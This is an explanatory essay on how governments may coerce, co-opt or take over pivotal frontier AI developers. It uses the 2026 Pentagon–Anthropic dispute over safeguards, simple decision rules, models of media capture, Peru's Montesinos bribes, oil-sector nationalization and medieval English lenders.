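# Pivotal AI firms as targets of state capture and coercion

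## Pivotal firms and the ways a state can control them

A few companies train the most capable AI models, and US military and intelligence agencies have come to rely on those models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, until that Friday to grant the military unrestricted access to its model, Claude. If the company refused, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier that endangers national security, or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act. That 1950 law lets the president direct private production for national defense.

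Anthropic was refusing to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Two days after the meeting, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They contradict each other as findings of fact, but they fit together fairly well as penalties, because a government can compel a supplier it cannot replace and shut out one it can. A Defense official told Axios that the talks were still going on because "we need them and we need them now."

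Some people think that kind of need gives the company power, because if only one firm can supply a tool, its refusal to supply it for surveillance limits the government even where no statute does. Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon*, an essay first published at The Conversation, goes further and argues that companies owe the constitutional order a duty to resist autocratic demands. Others think the need makes the company worth controlling. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, predicts that the state's position will harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable. *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) argues against relying on either the government or the company. It calls for new legal limits on military surveillance and autonomous weapons, and for stronger legal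 protections in government procurement, so that less depends on what a company happens to refuse.

### Terms

A **pivotal firm** is a supplier that a government could not replace in time and at acceptable cost if the firm refused to supply it. Whether a firm is pivotal depends on the use and the time period, and has little to do with its size or whether its product is the best overall. In February 2026 several companies sold strong models, but Anthropic's Claude was the only one running in the military's classified systems. Elon Musk's xAI had just signed a contract to bring in its own model, and the Pentagon was speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google. Anthropic was therefore pivotal for classified work for roughly as long as it would take to install a rival model, and the Pentagon was shortening that time.

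A **check** is a party outside the executive whose refusal or objection limits what the executive does. A company that protests and then delivers is not a check, and neither is one that declines work a competitor soon takes over. In his statement, Amodei acknowledged the Pentagon's right to choose other contractors and promised a smooth handover to one. He was therefore claiming only that his company could stay out of certain uses, which is much weaker than a power to prevent them.

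**Coercion** means getting a firm to comply by threatening or imposing a penalty. A firm that complies keeps its existing business, but one that refuses ends up worse off than before the demand. **Co-optation** means getting a firm to comply by offering it benefits or a stake in the government's success, so a firm that declines stays where it was. **State capture of a firm** means that a government gains lasting influence over the firm's decisions. The firm loses its say over future demands, though it may grow richer. Coercion and co-optation can both lead to capture, but a firm that yields once under threat and refuses the next demand has kept its independence.

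Whether a state has penalized a firm or only withdrawn a benefit depends on the baseline. A government that stops buying from a firm withdraws only its own business, but a supply chain risk designation also affects the firm's dealings with other customers. The Pentagon issued one against Anthropic on March 4, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. Even on that reading, it affects sales in which the government is not the buyer. The baseline can also change over time. A firm that has hired staff and built systems around a government contract will feel the loss of that contract as a penalty, so years of co-optation can make later coercion easier.

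State capture of a firm is the reverse of regulatory capture, in which firms steer the agency that is supposed to regulate them. Political scientists also use "state capture" for private interests bending a state's laws to their own benefit, which is the opposite of the meaning here. A firm and a state can each have this kind of hold over the other. For example, a contractor may help write the procurement rules and still be unable to refuse the government, its main customer.

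Ordinary regulation differs from state control of a particular firm. A safety standard applies to every developer on published terms and leaves each free to choose its customers and contracts, whereas a demand that one named company drop its safeguards for one customer takes away that choice. The podcast host Robert Wiblin discusses the charge that people who spent years asking for government oversight of AI have no right to object when the government takes control. That charge treats oversight and control as the same thing.

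### The frontier market in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their products are ahead of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on December 3 as the time since a publicly sold closed model first reached each open model's score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months on its general index, but *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Alexander Barry, finds a wider gap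 in that field. The developers depend on cloud companies and chipmakers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to its amended stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It also rents Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI and has ordered more capacity that runs on Google's chips.

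For ordinary work, no developer is pivotal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person under eight hours. Once a government has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back. A developer still has leverage where a lead of a few months matters a great deal, and cyber operations are the obvious candidate. One of Axios's sources thought Claude was ahead of its rivals in that field in February, and it is also where open-weight models trail furthest. A US agency that will not run a Chinese model has to use an open one that is about six months behind. Its better alternative is usually another closed developer, provided that developer accepts the use that the first one refused. Google, for instance, would have had to agree to "all lawful purposes", the terms Anthropic had turned down.

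A firm's dependence on suppliers gives a government a second way to put pressure on it. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes Anthropic's terms with its suppliers. Anthropic can leave its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and have promised more financing if certain conditions are met. Cloud companies have also begun to pass information about AI firms to governments. The Cairo Review cites public reporting that Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, shortly before the government restricted access to it. Amazon was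 then both a supplier to Anthropic and a part-owner of it.

This dependence may shrink. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, presents the forecast that the two companies will control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers. It is less clear whether that would make Anthropic harder to control. A company with its own data centers rents from fewer companies, but it has to go to governments for power and permits.

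### Degrees of government control

In 2024 some forecasters expected a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would take over the leading developers and merge them. Other researchers instead proposed the idea of **soft nationalization**, in which the government gains increasing control over a firm that stays privately owned. They saw full nationalization, the transfer of ownership to the state, as a last resort because the parent companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each, their AI work was hard to separate from the rest of their business, and officials feared slowing it down. They argued that a government could get most of what it wanted by combining smaller measures, and listed thirteen sets of them. Critics replied that a contract or a reporting rule should hardly be called nationalization, and the proponents agreed that the word did not fit many of the individual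 measures.

The table ranks the main forms of control by how much they intrude on the firm, with examples from the 2024 list. A golden share is a share that gives its holder a veto over major decisions.

| Form of control | What the government obtains | Examples from the 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| Information demands | Knowledge of models, tests and computing clusters | Reporting duties, inspections, permanent liaison officers |
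| Conditions on purchase | Terms for its own use of the product | Contracts, development partnerships for military models |
| Conditions on release | A say over when a model goes out, and to whom | Licenses for particular uses, approval of customers |
| Directed production | A say over what the firm makes, and for whom first | Central allocation of computing power, joint management committees |
| Part ownership | Votes or vetoes inside the firm | Stakes of 10–25 percent, golden shares |
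| Full ownership | Every decision | Purchase of all shares |

The US government was already demanding information when the list appeared. A 2023 executive order had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. An order of June 2026 added a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. This process may not be fully voluntary in practice, since the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access from them. Officials can obtain a lot through jawboning, which means pressuring a private party without issuing a formal order.

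The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over conditions on purchase. The Pentagon said it would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use". A supplier can normally avoid such a condition by giving up the sale, unless the government penalizes it for doing so.

The June order rejects any licensing of models, yet the government restricted a release that same summer. It directed a temporary limit on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's more closely held Mythos 5, because it believed it had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. A condition on release constrains a firm more than a condition on government purchases, because it governs what the firm may sell to everyone else.

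AI developers have so far been threatened with directed production but not subjected to it. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritize particular contracts, as happened with vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it to make Anthropic strip the safeguards from its model would have extended that power from the order in which a firm serves its customers to the design of its product.

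The government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and President Trump has raised the idea of stakes in AI developers. How much control a stake buys depends on the votes that come with it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, a company owned by the founders is to hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust of financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. A government that bought shares on the market would get little beyond a financial interest, and would have to negotiate for a golden share or a board seat. Full state ownership is still hypothetical in the United States, though *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the filing.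 Anthropic also warns in the filing of "political backlash" over its stance on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded one developer, a measure that appears in none of the thirteen sets. The 2024 forecast instead described a state that draws developers closer through contracts, liaison officers and board seats. Exclusion can discipline a whole industry if the remaining firms take note of the consequences.

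### Evidence for and against each view

Two costs determine what a refusal can achieve. **Switching cost** is the money, time and capability a government loses by replacing a supplier. **Coercion cost** is what it loses by forcing its current supplier to comply, including lawsuits, political damage and lost cooperation. If the refused use is worth more to the government than at least one of these costs, the government can get what it wants by replacing or coercing the supplier, and the refusal probably only delays it.

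A case supports the view of firms as checks on government if a government wanted a particular use, a pivotal firm refused, the government went without for as long as the use mattered, and the firm could still refuse the next demand. It supports the opposing view if the government pressured the firm because it needed the product, and gained either that use or lasting influence over the firm. The outcome may take years to judge, because a company can win a public dispute and then accept a contract two years later that gives the government what it wanted.

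Many disputes will satisfy neither test. If a rival steps in at once, the firm was never pivotal, and its refusal is evidence of little besides its principles. If a court strikes down the penalty, the court checked the government, and it might have ruled the same way for a firm that the government could easily replace. Support from allies also makes a firm harder to coerce, whether or not anyone can replace its product. Wiblin notes that OpenAI and Microsoft, both competitors of Anthropic, supported its case against the designation.

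Changes over time are more informative than single outcomes. Suppose a firm has been refusing to allow some use of its product, and good substitutes then appear. If the government becomes harsher, the firm's indispensability had been protecting it. If the government loses interest and buys elsewhere, indispensability had been attracting the pressure. A similar test compares firms that refused the same demand but differed in how easily the government could replace them. Both comparisons have to account for a biased record, because refusals make news, while firms that agree quietly or never write the restriction into their contracts leave little evidence.

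## Why a firm's leverage gives the state a reason to control it

When a firm refuses to allow some use of its product, a government can give up that use, buy from another firm, or force the firm to allow it. The harder the firm is to replace, the more the government gains by overriding the refusal. A simple rule with invented numbers illustrates when that gain is large enough to lead to coercion.

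### A decision rule

Let G be the value to the state of the refused use, s the switching cost and c the coercion cost. Let d be the benefit to the state if punishing this firm deters other suppliers from refusing. A state that decides against coercion loses G if it gives up the use, or s if it pays to replace the supplier, and it will choose the smaller loss. Coercion avoids that loss and brings in d as well. The state therefore coerces when

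c < min(G, s) + d

where min(G, s) is the smaller of G and s. Otherwise it buys elsewhere if s is below G, and accepts the refusal if s is above G. In the table, G is always 100.

| s | c | d | min(G, s) + d | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 10 | Buys elsewhere |
| 200 | 40 | 0 | 100 | Coerces the firm |
| 200 | 120 | 0 | 100 | Accepts the refusal |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Coerces a firm it could replace |

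If replacing the firm costs only 10, the state has no reason to spend 40 on forcing it, because it can buy elsewhere and still get the use that the firm refused. If switching costs 200, the firm is pivotal. The state would then lose 100 by respecting the refusal, so it is worth spending 40 to override it. Becoming indispensable thus exposes the firm to coercion it would otherwise have escaped, and its refusal holds only if coercion costs the state more than 100.

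A state can also have reason to coerce a firm it could replace, to deter other suppliers from refusing. In the last row, coercing the firm costs 30 more than replacing it, but the state gains 50 because other suppliers stop refusing. So a state's punishment of a firm is weak evidence that the firm was pivotal.

Leverage protects a firm only if it makes the state lose more from coercion than it gains. A firm whose engineers run a government's systems every day is hard to replace, and those engineers can slow the work down if someone forces them to do it. A firm that is hard to replace because it holds a patent has no such way to make the state lose from coercion.

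The rule treats the state as a single actor that knows every cost, and it assumes that a coerced firm gives in and delivers what the state wants. It also leaves out the possibility that a government offers a firm money or favors instead of threatening it, which economists have studied closely for newspapers and television.

### Buying silence from the press

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, asked when a government can buy the silence of a legally free press. In their model, voters must decide whether to re-elect a politician before they can tell how well that politician has served them. If the politician is bad, all n news outlets may obtain proof of it. Outlets cannot invent news, so the politician can influence them only by paying them to suppress the proof.

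The audience for the story is worth *a* in revenue, which the outlets that publish share equally. A single outlet can inform every voter, so the politician must buy the silence of all of them or none. An outlet that publishes while the others stay silent earns the full *a*, so each will accept no less than *a* for its silence, even though it would earn only *a*/*n* if all *n* outlets published.

Laws, courts and the risk of exposure also make it costly to pass benefits to an outlet. The politician must spend τ (the Greek letter tau) for each unit that the outlet receives. Each outlet therefore costs τa, and the whole industry costs nτa. If staying in office is worth r, the politician buys silence when nτa is less than r, which is the same as

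n < r / (τa)

Suppose the office is worth r = 100 to the politician, a is 10 and τ is 2, so that each outlet costs 20 to silence. The politician will pay 80 to silence four outlets, but silencing six would cost 120, more than the office is worth, so the story comes out. If the politician only had to match what each outlet would earn when all of them published, the total would be 20 for any number of outlets. More outlets make silence more expensive because any one of them can ruin the deal by publishing.

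In this model, an outlet's leverage raises the price of its silence but does not guarantee its independence, because the politician will still pay that price when r is large enough. Ownership also affects τ. Besley and Prat expect an owner with other businesses to be easier to reward, since the government can use policy to benefit those businesses. Until 2003, for example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers and stood to gain from car import restrictions and road spending.

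One extension of the model comes close to the claim that more capable firms attract capture. Outlets choose how much to invest in reporting, and the market divides into a few strong outlets and many weak ones. The government pays only the strong ones. If a scandal is so easy to find that the weak outlets also find it, the government has too many outlets to buy and gives up.

Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where newspaper ownership was concentrated, the average was 10.8 years, against 5.3 where it was less concentrated. These are correlations, as Besley and Prat acknowledge, and a ruler who stays for decades also has more time to acquire newspapers.

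A later model, in Trombetta and Rossignoli's *The Price of Silence* (2020), reverses the result about the number of outlets. It assumes that many voters do not look for political news, so one outlet informs only part of the electorate. It also assumes that profits rise more than proportionally with readership, so small outlets earn very little. When there are many outlets, the politician can then let a few publish and still win the election. A bribed outlet that published anyway would have to share its readers with the outlets that were not bribed, so it accepts a smaller bribe.

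In a simplified version with invented numbers and without τ, an outlet's profit is 100 times the square of its share of interested readers, and the politician can safely leave one outlet in ten free. Capturing a single outlet costs 100. Capturing five costs 500, because the politician cannot leave any of them free and each would have all the readers if it published alone. With a hundred outlets, ten stay free. Any of the other ninety would get one-eleventh of the readers by publishing and would earn less than 1, so capturing all ninety costs about 74. A politician willing to spend 150 can therefore capture a market of one outlet or a hundred, but not a market of five.

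Trombetta and Rossignoli need both assumptions for this result. If profits were proportional to readership, the price of each outlet would not fall fast enough to lower the total. They argue more broadly that financially weak firms are cheap to influence. They cite Bulgaria, where most traditional outlets lose money and public institutions are the biggest advertisers, so every government gets favorable coverage.

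### The price list from Peru

Bribe prices seldom come to light, but Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's secret-police chief under President Alberto Fujimori, kept records of what he paid. He bribed politicians, judges and media owners, asked them for receipts and filmed the meetings. McMillan and Zoido used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) to compare what he paid each group, though their total for judges is partly a guess.

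| Recipients | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 | Enough for a majority in Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges | Enough for a majority on the Supreme Court |
| Largest television channels | $500,000–1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels | Every widely watched channel |

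The last column explains much of the difference in price. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and others to inform on their colleagues. He had 69 opposition members to choose from, so none could demand much. Television owners could hold out for more because a single independent channel could broadcast what the others were hiding. McMillan and Zoido add that television reached nearly everyone, and that judges and opposition politicians depended on it to expose wrongdoing. Television owners were also richer than judges, though heavy debts made them more willing to sell.

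The television owners signed contracts that gave Montesinos close control over their news. Channel 2, for example, received $500,000 a month and let him review each day's news programs before they aired.

Montesinos had tried and failed to buy that channel from an earlier owner, Baruch Ivcher, who later told a reporter that he had refused $19 million for a government veto over its news. In 1997, after the channel had reported on Montesinos's income and on the torture of intelligence agents, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Protesters demonstrated in Lima, the US House of Representatives condemned Peru, and Fujimori withdrew the country from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after the court held a hearing on the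 case. Montesinos silenced a channel in this way only once. The backlash did not save Ivcher, but it probably helps explain why Montesinos paid the other owners.

Montesinos never bribed Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. In September 2000 it repeatedly showed a video of him paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. A single channel outside his deal with the broadcasters was enough to break the deal, because the other channels then showed the video too. The government collapsed, though the economy was already weak and many Peruvians believed that Fujimori had rigged that year's election, which also contributed.

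In Besley and Prat's model, having many outlets protects the press because a government that wants silence must capture all of them. This protection does not extend to AI developers, because a government that wants a service needs only one willing supplier. If four developers can do the work and three refuse, the government buys from the fourth. A larger number of developers makes it more likely that one will agree, which weakens any one developer's refusal. A developer with several capable rivals is replaceable, much like an opposition member of Peru's Congress.

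There are two exceptions. If only one firm can do the work, it can hold out as a television owner could. If several firms learn of an abuse and are free to reveal it, the government needs all of them to stay silent.

Besley and Prat's politician can also only make offers, so the model covers co-optation but not coercion, and Ivcher's treatment falls outside it.

### The argument applied to AI companies

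Ben Thompson applied a version of this reasoning to AI in his technology newsletter, Stratechery, in March 2026, after the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Anthropic and Alignment* starts from Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nuclear weapons limit what even the United States can do to a country that has them. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, a private developer that sets terms for the military is building a power base that could rival the state's, and the government has an incentive to destroy it. He doesn't think the law would settle such a conflict, because law depends on someone with the power to enforce it.

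Thompson therefore predicts that the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president. He also believes that elected officials, rather than company executives, should control military power, but his prediction does not depend on that belief.

Thompson accepts that current models do not rival the US military, so his claim is about where the technology is heading. The nuclear comparison still goes too far, because a country with nuclear weapons can use them against the United States, while a developer that declines surveillance work only withholds a product. That refusal gives the government a reason to find another supplier, but a reason to destroy the company only if the company might turn its models against the state or if destroying it would deter other suppliers from refusing.

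The events of that week fit the deterrence explanation fairly well. According to Stratechery, OpenAI announced a deal for classified use of its models on the same Friday that the government moved against Anthropic. If the government had a substitute, it could have simply stopped buying from Anthropic. Thompson's two options also leave out the possibility that coercion does the state more harm than good. He writes that the designation dismayed nearly everyone, including people who reject a company veto over the military, and such opposition is part of c.

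Opposition can also fade. Alex Karp, chief executive of the military contractor Palantir, warned at a conference that month that Silicon Valley was inviting nationalization if it took people's white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military, as Fortune (2026) reported. Palantir has an interest in AI developers cooperating with the Pentagon, but the warning is still plausible under the rule, since a government faces less political resistance when it coerces an industry that voters resent.

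Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted state control two years earlier without assuming that any company would refuse anything. He expected AI to approach superintelligence (systems much smarter than humans) within a few years. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build such systems. Leading developers would merge more or less "voluntarily", and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay private, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

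Aschenbrenner's reasons concern the technology's military importance. He argues that private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies, that competition pushes them to neglect safety, and that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. On this view, a developer that agrees to every government request is no safer from control than one that refuses. By early December 2026 the government had not merged the leading developers, but the period in which Aschenbrenner expected the project to begin does not end for another two years.

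Aschenbrenner also rejects the hope that companies can serve as checks on the government. He argues that Americans rely on courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain their government's use of nuclear weapons, not on companies with arsenals of their own. This is a reason to strengthen those institutions, but it does not show that a company's refusal is useless where they fail. In Peru, the judges had largely failed by the time a cable channel brought the government down.

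### What coercion costs the state

The main reply to these predictions is that a government can force a company to hand over a model but not force its researchers to build a good successor. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former engineer at a frontier developer writing as jhallard, works through an imagined escalation between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

The Pentagon first obtains an existing model on its own terms. Within about three months, rivals have better ones. The Pentagon then demands the newest model, but that model refuses certain tasks because of how Anthropic trained it. Removing those refusals takes more training, so the government compels that as well. Staff do the work, but they stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves and take twice as long. A few key researchers resign. Investors value the company less because of the new political risk, which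 makes its computing bills harder to pay. The government guarantees those bills in exchange for board seats, and security rules slow the research further. By the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This scenario casts doubt on the rule's assumption that a coerced firm delivers the full value of G. Forcing the pivotal firm to comply would cost the state 40. If the firm's staff then deliver only 30 percent of the value, the state gains 30, which is less than the cost, and it would do better to accept the refusal. This objection is weaker where the state wants something the firm has already built. A model that is a few months old may be good enough for sorting intercepted messages, in which case the state loses little when the researchers leave.

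Punishing one firm can also harm other companies. Dean Ball, in comments collected by the Foundation for American Innovation, warned that a supply chain risk designation would make investors doubt whether Anthropic was worth funding and could discourage investment in American developers generally. A government that punishes one firm to discipline the rest may therefore have weaker suppliers, which reduces d.

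These costs deter a government only if officials expect them. According to jhallard, a government can easily observe test scores and compliance reports but will struggle to see how fast a company turns research into new models, and would not notice the first slowdown. Officials may also leave office before the damage appears. A government that underestimates c will coerce a firm even when doing so is a mistake and the firm has correctly predicted the consequences.

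Some of the obvious threats a firm could make are weaker than they look. Its researchers can resign, but Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could, and probably would, use existing export controls to stop a company from moving abroad. A high valuation may not protect a firm from a takeover either. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government might be able to take control of Anthropic for much less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was aiming for when it listed its shares.

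The protection staff provide may also be temporary. AI developers are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard accepts that success would undo much of the argument. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce because so many people can leave or do poor work. If 15 executives run largely automated research, the government can pressure them individually, as it already does with defense contractors. A government might wait for that to happen. More capable models would also make the refused uses more valuable, raising G. Even if G stayed at 100, a state that accepts a refusal when coercion costs 120 would start to coerce once that cost fell to 90.

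## When governments take over firms instead of bargaining with them

A government that forces a company to meet one demand has to bargain again with the same managers and staff over the next. Taking over the company ends that bargaining, but it can drive away the people who made the company valuable. Economists have studied this choice closely in the oil industry, where governments seized many foreign-owned operations in the 1970s.

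### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described the **obsolescing bargain** between a foreign company and a host government. The company starts out in a strong position because the government wants its money and skills, and the company could invest elsewhere. The government gains the upper hand once the company has built something it cannot move. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls this the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments, and describes the company's assets as turning into hostages.

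In an oil concession, for example, nobody knows at first how much oil the ground holds, and the government lacks the equipment and expertise to find out. A company offers to drill in return for a large share of the profits, and the government accepts because the company might otherwise go to another country. The company finds oil and spends, say, $10 billion on wells, pipelines and an export terminal. Local engineers learn how to run them. The government then asks for a bigger share. It can demand much more because the company will keep operating as long as its income covers its running costs, even if it never recovers the $10 billion. If local engineers can run the field, the government can also do without the company.

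In December 2006 Shell had to sell a controlling stake in Sakhalin-2, a huge Russian oil and gas project, to the national gas company Gazprom. A state environmental agency had threatened to withdraw Shell's license, according to the economics website VoxEU. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) notes that most observers saw the sale as a possible textbook case of "hold-up", in which a government goes back on its promises after a company has invested.

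Companies expect governments to seize assets and protect themselves by investing slowly. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *I'll pay you later*, examined 2,620 oil and gas sites owned by the seven largest oil multinationals. In countries with weak institutions, investment, production and tax payments came about two years later than elsewhere. Because of this delay, a government that seizes a site early loses most of the investment and taxes still to come. The delay disappeared after a company had worked in a country for roughly 20 years.

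### Why oil states seized companies they could have taxed

Foreign oil companies usually run fields more efficiently than governments do, so a government should earn more by leaving them in place and taxing them heavily. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) used cases from around the world between 1960 and 2006 to try to explain why governments nationalized anyway.

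Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin argue that governments seize oil fields instead of bargaining with companies because neither side can make a binding promise. The government enforces the contract and is also a party to it, so nobody can hold it to a promise not to seize the field. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (2008), an earlier version of their study, adds that the company cannot commit to paying high taxes.

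A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two problems combine. Let R be this year's revenue from the field and T the tax on it. If the state seizes the field, it gains the R − T that the company would have kept, but it loses L in later years because production becomes less efficient and new investment stops. It therefore leaves the company alone only if R − T is no more than L. The company, for its part, expects future profits of V if it stays, and will refuse to pay a tax larger than V. Some level of tax satisfies both sides only if

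R ≤ L + V

Suppose L is 60 and V is 100. In a normal year R is 100, and both sides will accept any tax between 40 and 100. Then the oil price doubles and R rises to 200. The state will now seize the field unless it receives at least 140, but the company will pay no more than 100, so the state seizes it. The seizure is inefficient, even though each side acted sensibly, because the two sides together lose 160 in future income, while this year's 200 only changes hands.

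The result depends on the boom being temporary. If L and V had doubled along with R, the bargain would have survived. It would also have survived if a court or legislature could have punished the government for the seizure. A penalty worth 50 would have raised L to 110, and the two sides could then have agreed on a tax between 90 and 100.

To test the model, Guriev and his coauthors extended an existing list of seizures of foreign-owned oil producers. The version that they summarized for VoxEU covered 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. They measured the oil price by how far it departed from its long-run trend, which they estimated with the equation

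ln pₜ = α ln pₜ₋₁ + β₁ + β₂t + β₃t² + εₜ

where pₜ is the price in year t and εₜ is the part that the previous year's price and the trend do not explain. They then estimated how the chance of a nationalization in a given country and year varied with the price and with two ratings of its political institutions: limits on the executive and level of democracy. Country fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with itself at other times, removed lasting differences such as geography. Nationalization was likelier when prices were high and when institutions were weak.

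*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014) estimates the size of these effects using data on 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005. It counts the creation of a majority state-owned oil company as a nationalization. The estimated chance of nationalization in a given year was about 1 percent at an average oil price. It rose to about 4 percent when the price was three standard deviations above average, which is very rare. The estimated chance was 3 percent in a full autocracy and less than 1 percent in a full democracy, though Mahdavi regards the evidence for this effect as weak to modest. The estimate for the United States peaked at 10 percent in 1974, but no nationalization followed.

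A legislature alone may not restrain a ruler. Wilson and Wright (2015), in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, used the Guriev data to study dictatorships. Under military or party rule, governments without a legislature seized oil companies in 4.0 percent of years, compared with 0.6 percent for those with one. After the paper added controls and compared each country with itself over time, a legislature lowered the yearly risk in these regimes by 5.7 percentage points. Under monarchs and personal dictators, it raised the risk by 2.8 points. One plausible reason for the difference is that a legislature restrains a ruler only if it has some power of its own.

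The effect of the oil price is harder to isolate than these figures suggest. Wilson and Wright list 61 cases, counting each country once for every year in which it seized an oil company. Of these, 52 were in the 1970s and none were between 1981 and 2005. Since the world oil price is the same for every country, comparing the same country across years cannot separate the effect of the price from that of anything else that changed worldwide at the same time. Paltseva and colleagues argue, for example, that between about 1968 and 1973 Western powers became much less willing to use military force on behalf of their oil companies. Seizure thus became safer at about the time it became more profitable. Mahdavi also finds that nationalizations came in waves, probably because each one made retaliation against the next less likely.

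Kobrin, whose list Guriev and his coauthors extended, found that even between 1960 and 1976, governments in developing countries expropriated fewer than 5 percent of foreign-owned firms across all industries.

### Medieval lenders and their replacements

An oil field keeps producing after a government expels the company that developed it, but a king who seizes a lender's property still needs someone to lend to him the following year. *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (Veitch 1986) treats the relationship between kings and their lenders as a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps only while continuing is worth more than ending it. If the king breaks the agreement, the lender's only remedy is to stop dealing with him, and that threat doesn't deter the king if another group is ready to lend.

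England seems to fit this pattern. When Edward I expelled the country's Jews in 1290, they had long been its main lenders, but he had richer ones available. Veitch cites a rough estimate that the Jews' total wealth in 1274 was no more than £6,000, while Italian merchants, who also lent to the crown, bought more than £23,000 of English wool in a typical year.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it sets one group's total wealth against another's yearly purchases. It also uses figures from 1274, decades after Edward's father, Henry III, began imposing ruinous taxes on the Jewish community, so the community's wealth was small partly because the crown had already taken so much of it.

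Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, argues that Jewish lenders were protected because they lent mostly to the king's subjects and the king taxed the proceeds. By one estimate, this revenue was £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, about a seventh of the crown's income. Seizing the loans would have ended it. Seizure would become more attractive if competing lenders pushed down interest rates, leaving the king less to tax, or if he suddenly needed money. Barzel rejects part of Veitch's explanation, in which a king delays repudiating his debts for as long as he expects new loans to exceed his interest payments, because no lender could stay in business on those terms.

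Barzel's account fits the timing fairly well. The crown protected Jewish lenders until Henry III's reign, which began in 1216, and Italian lenders were prominent in England for much of the century that followed. But with only one country and one sequence of events, we can't separate the effect of the Italians' arrival from the effects of the king's need for money and of hatred of Jews, to which Edward apparently yielded in 1290.

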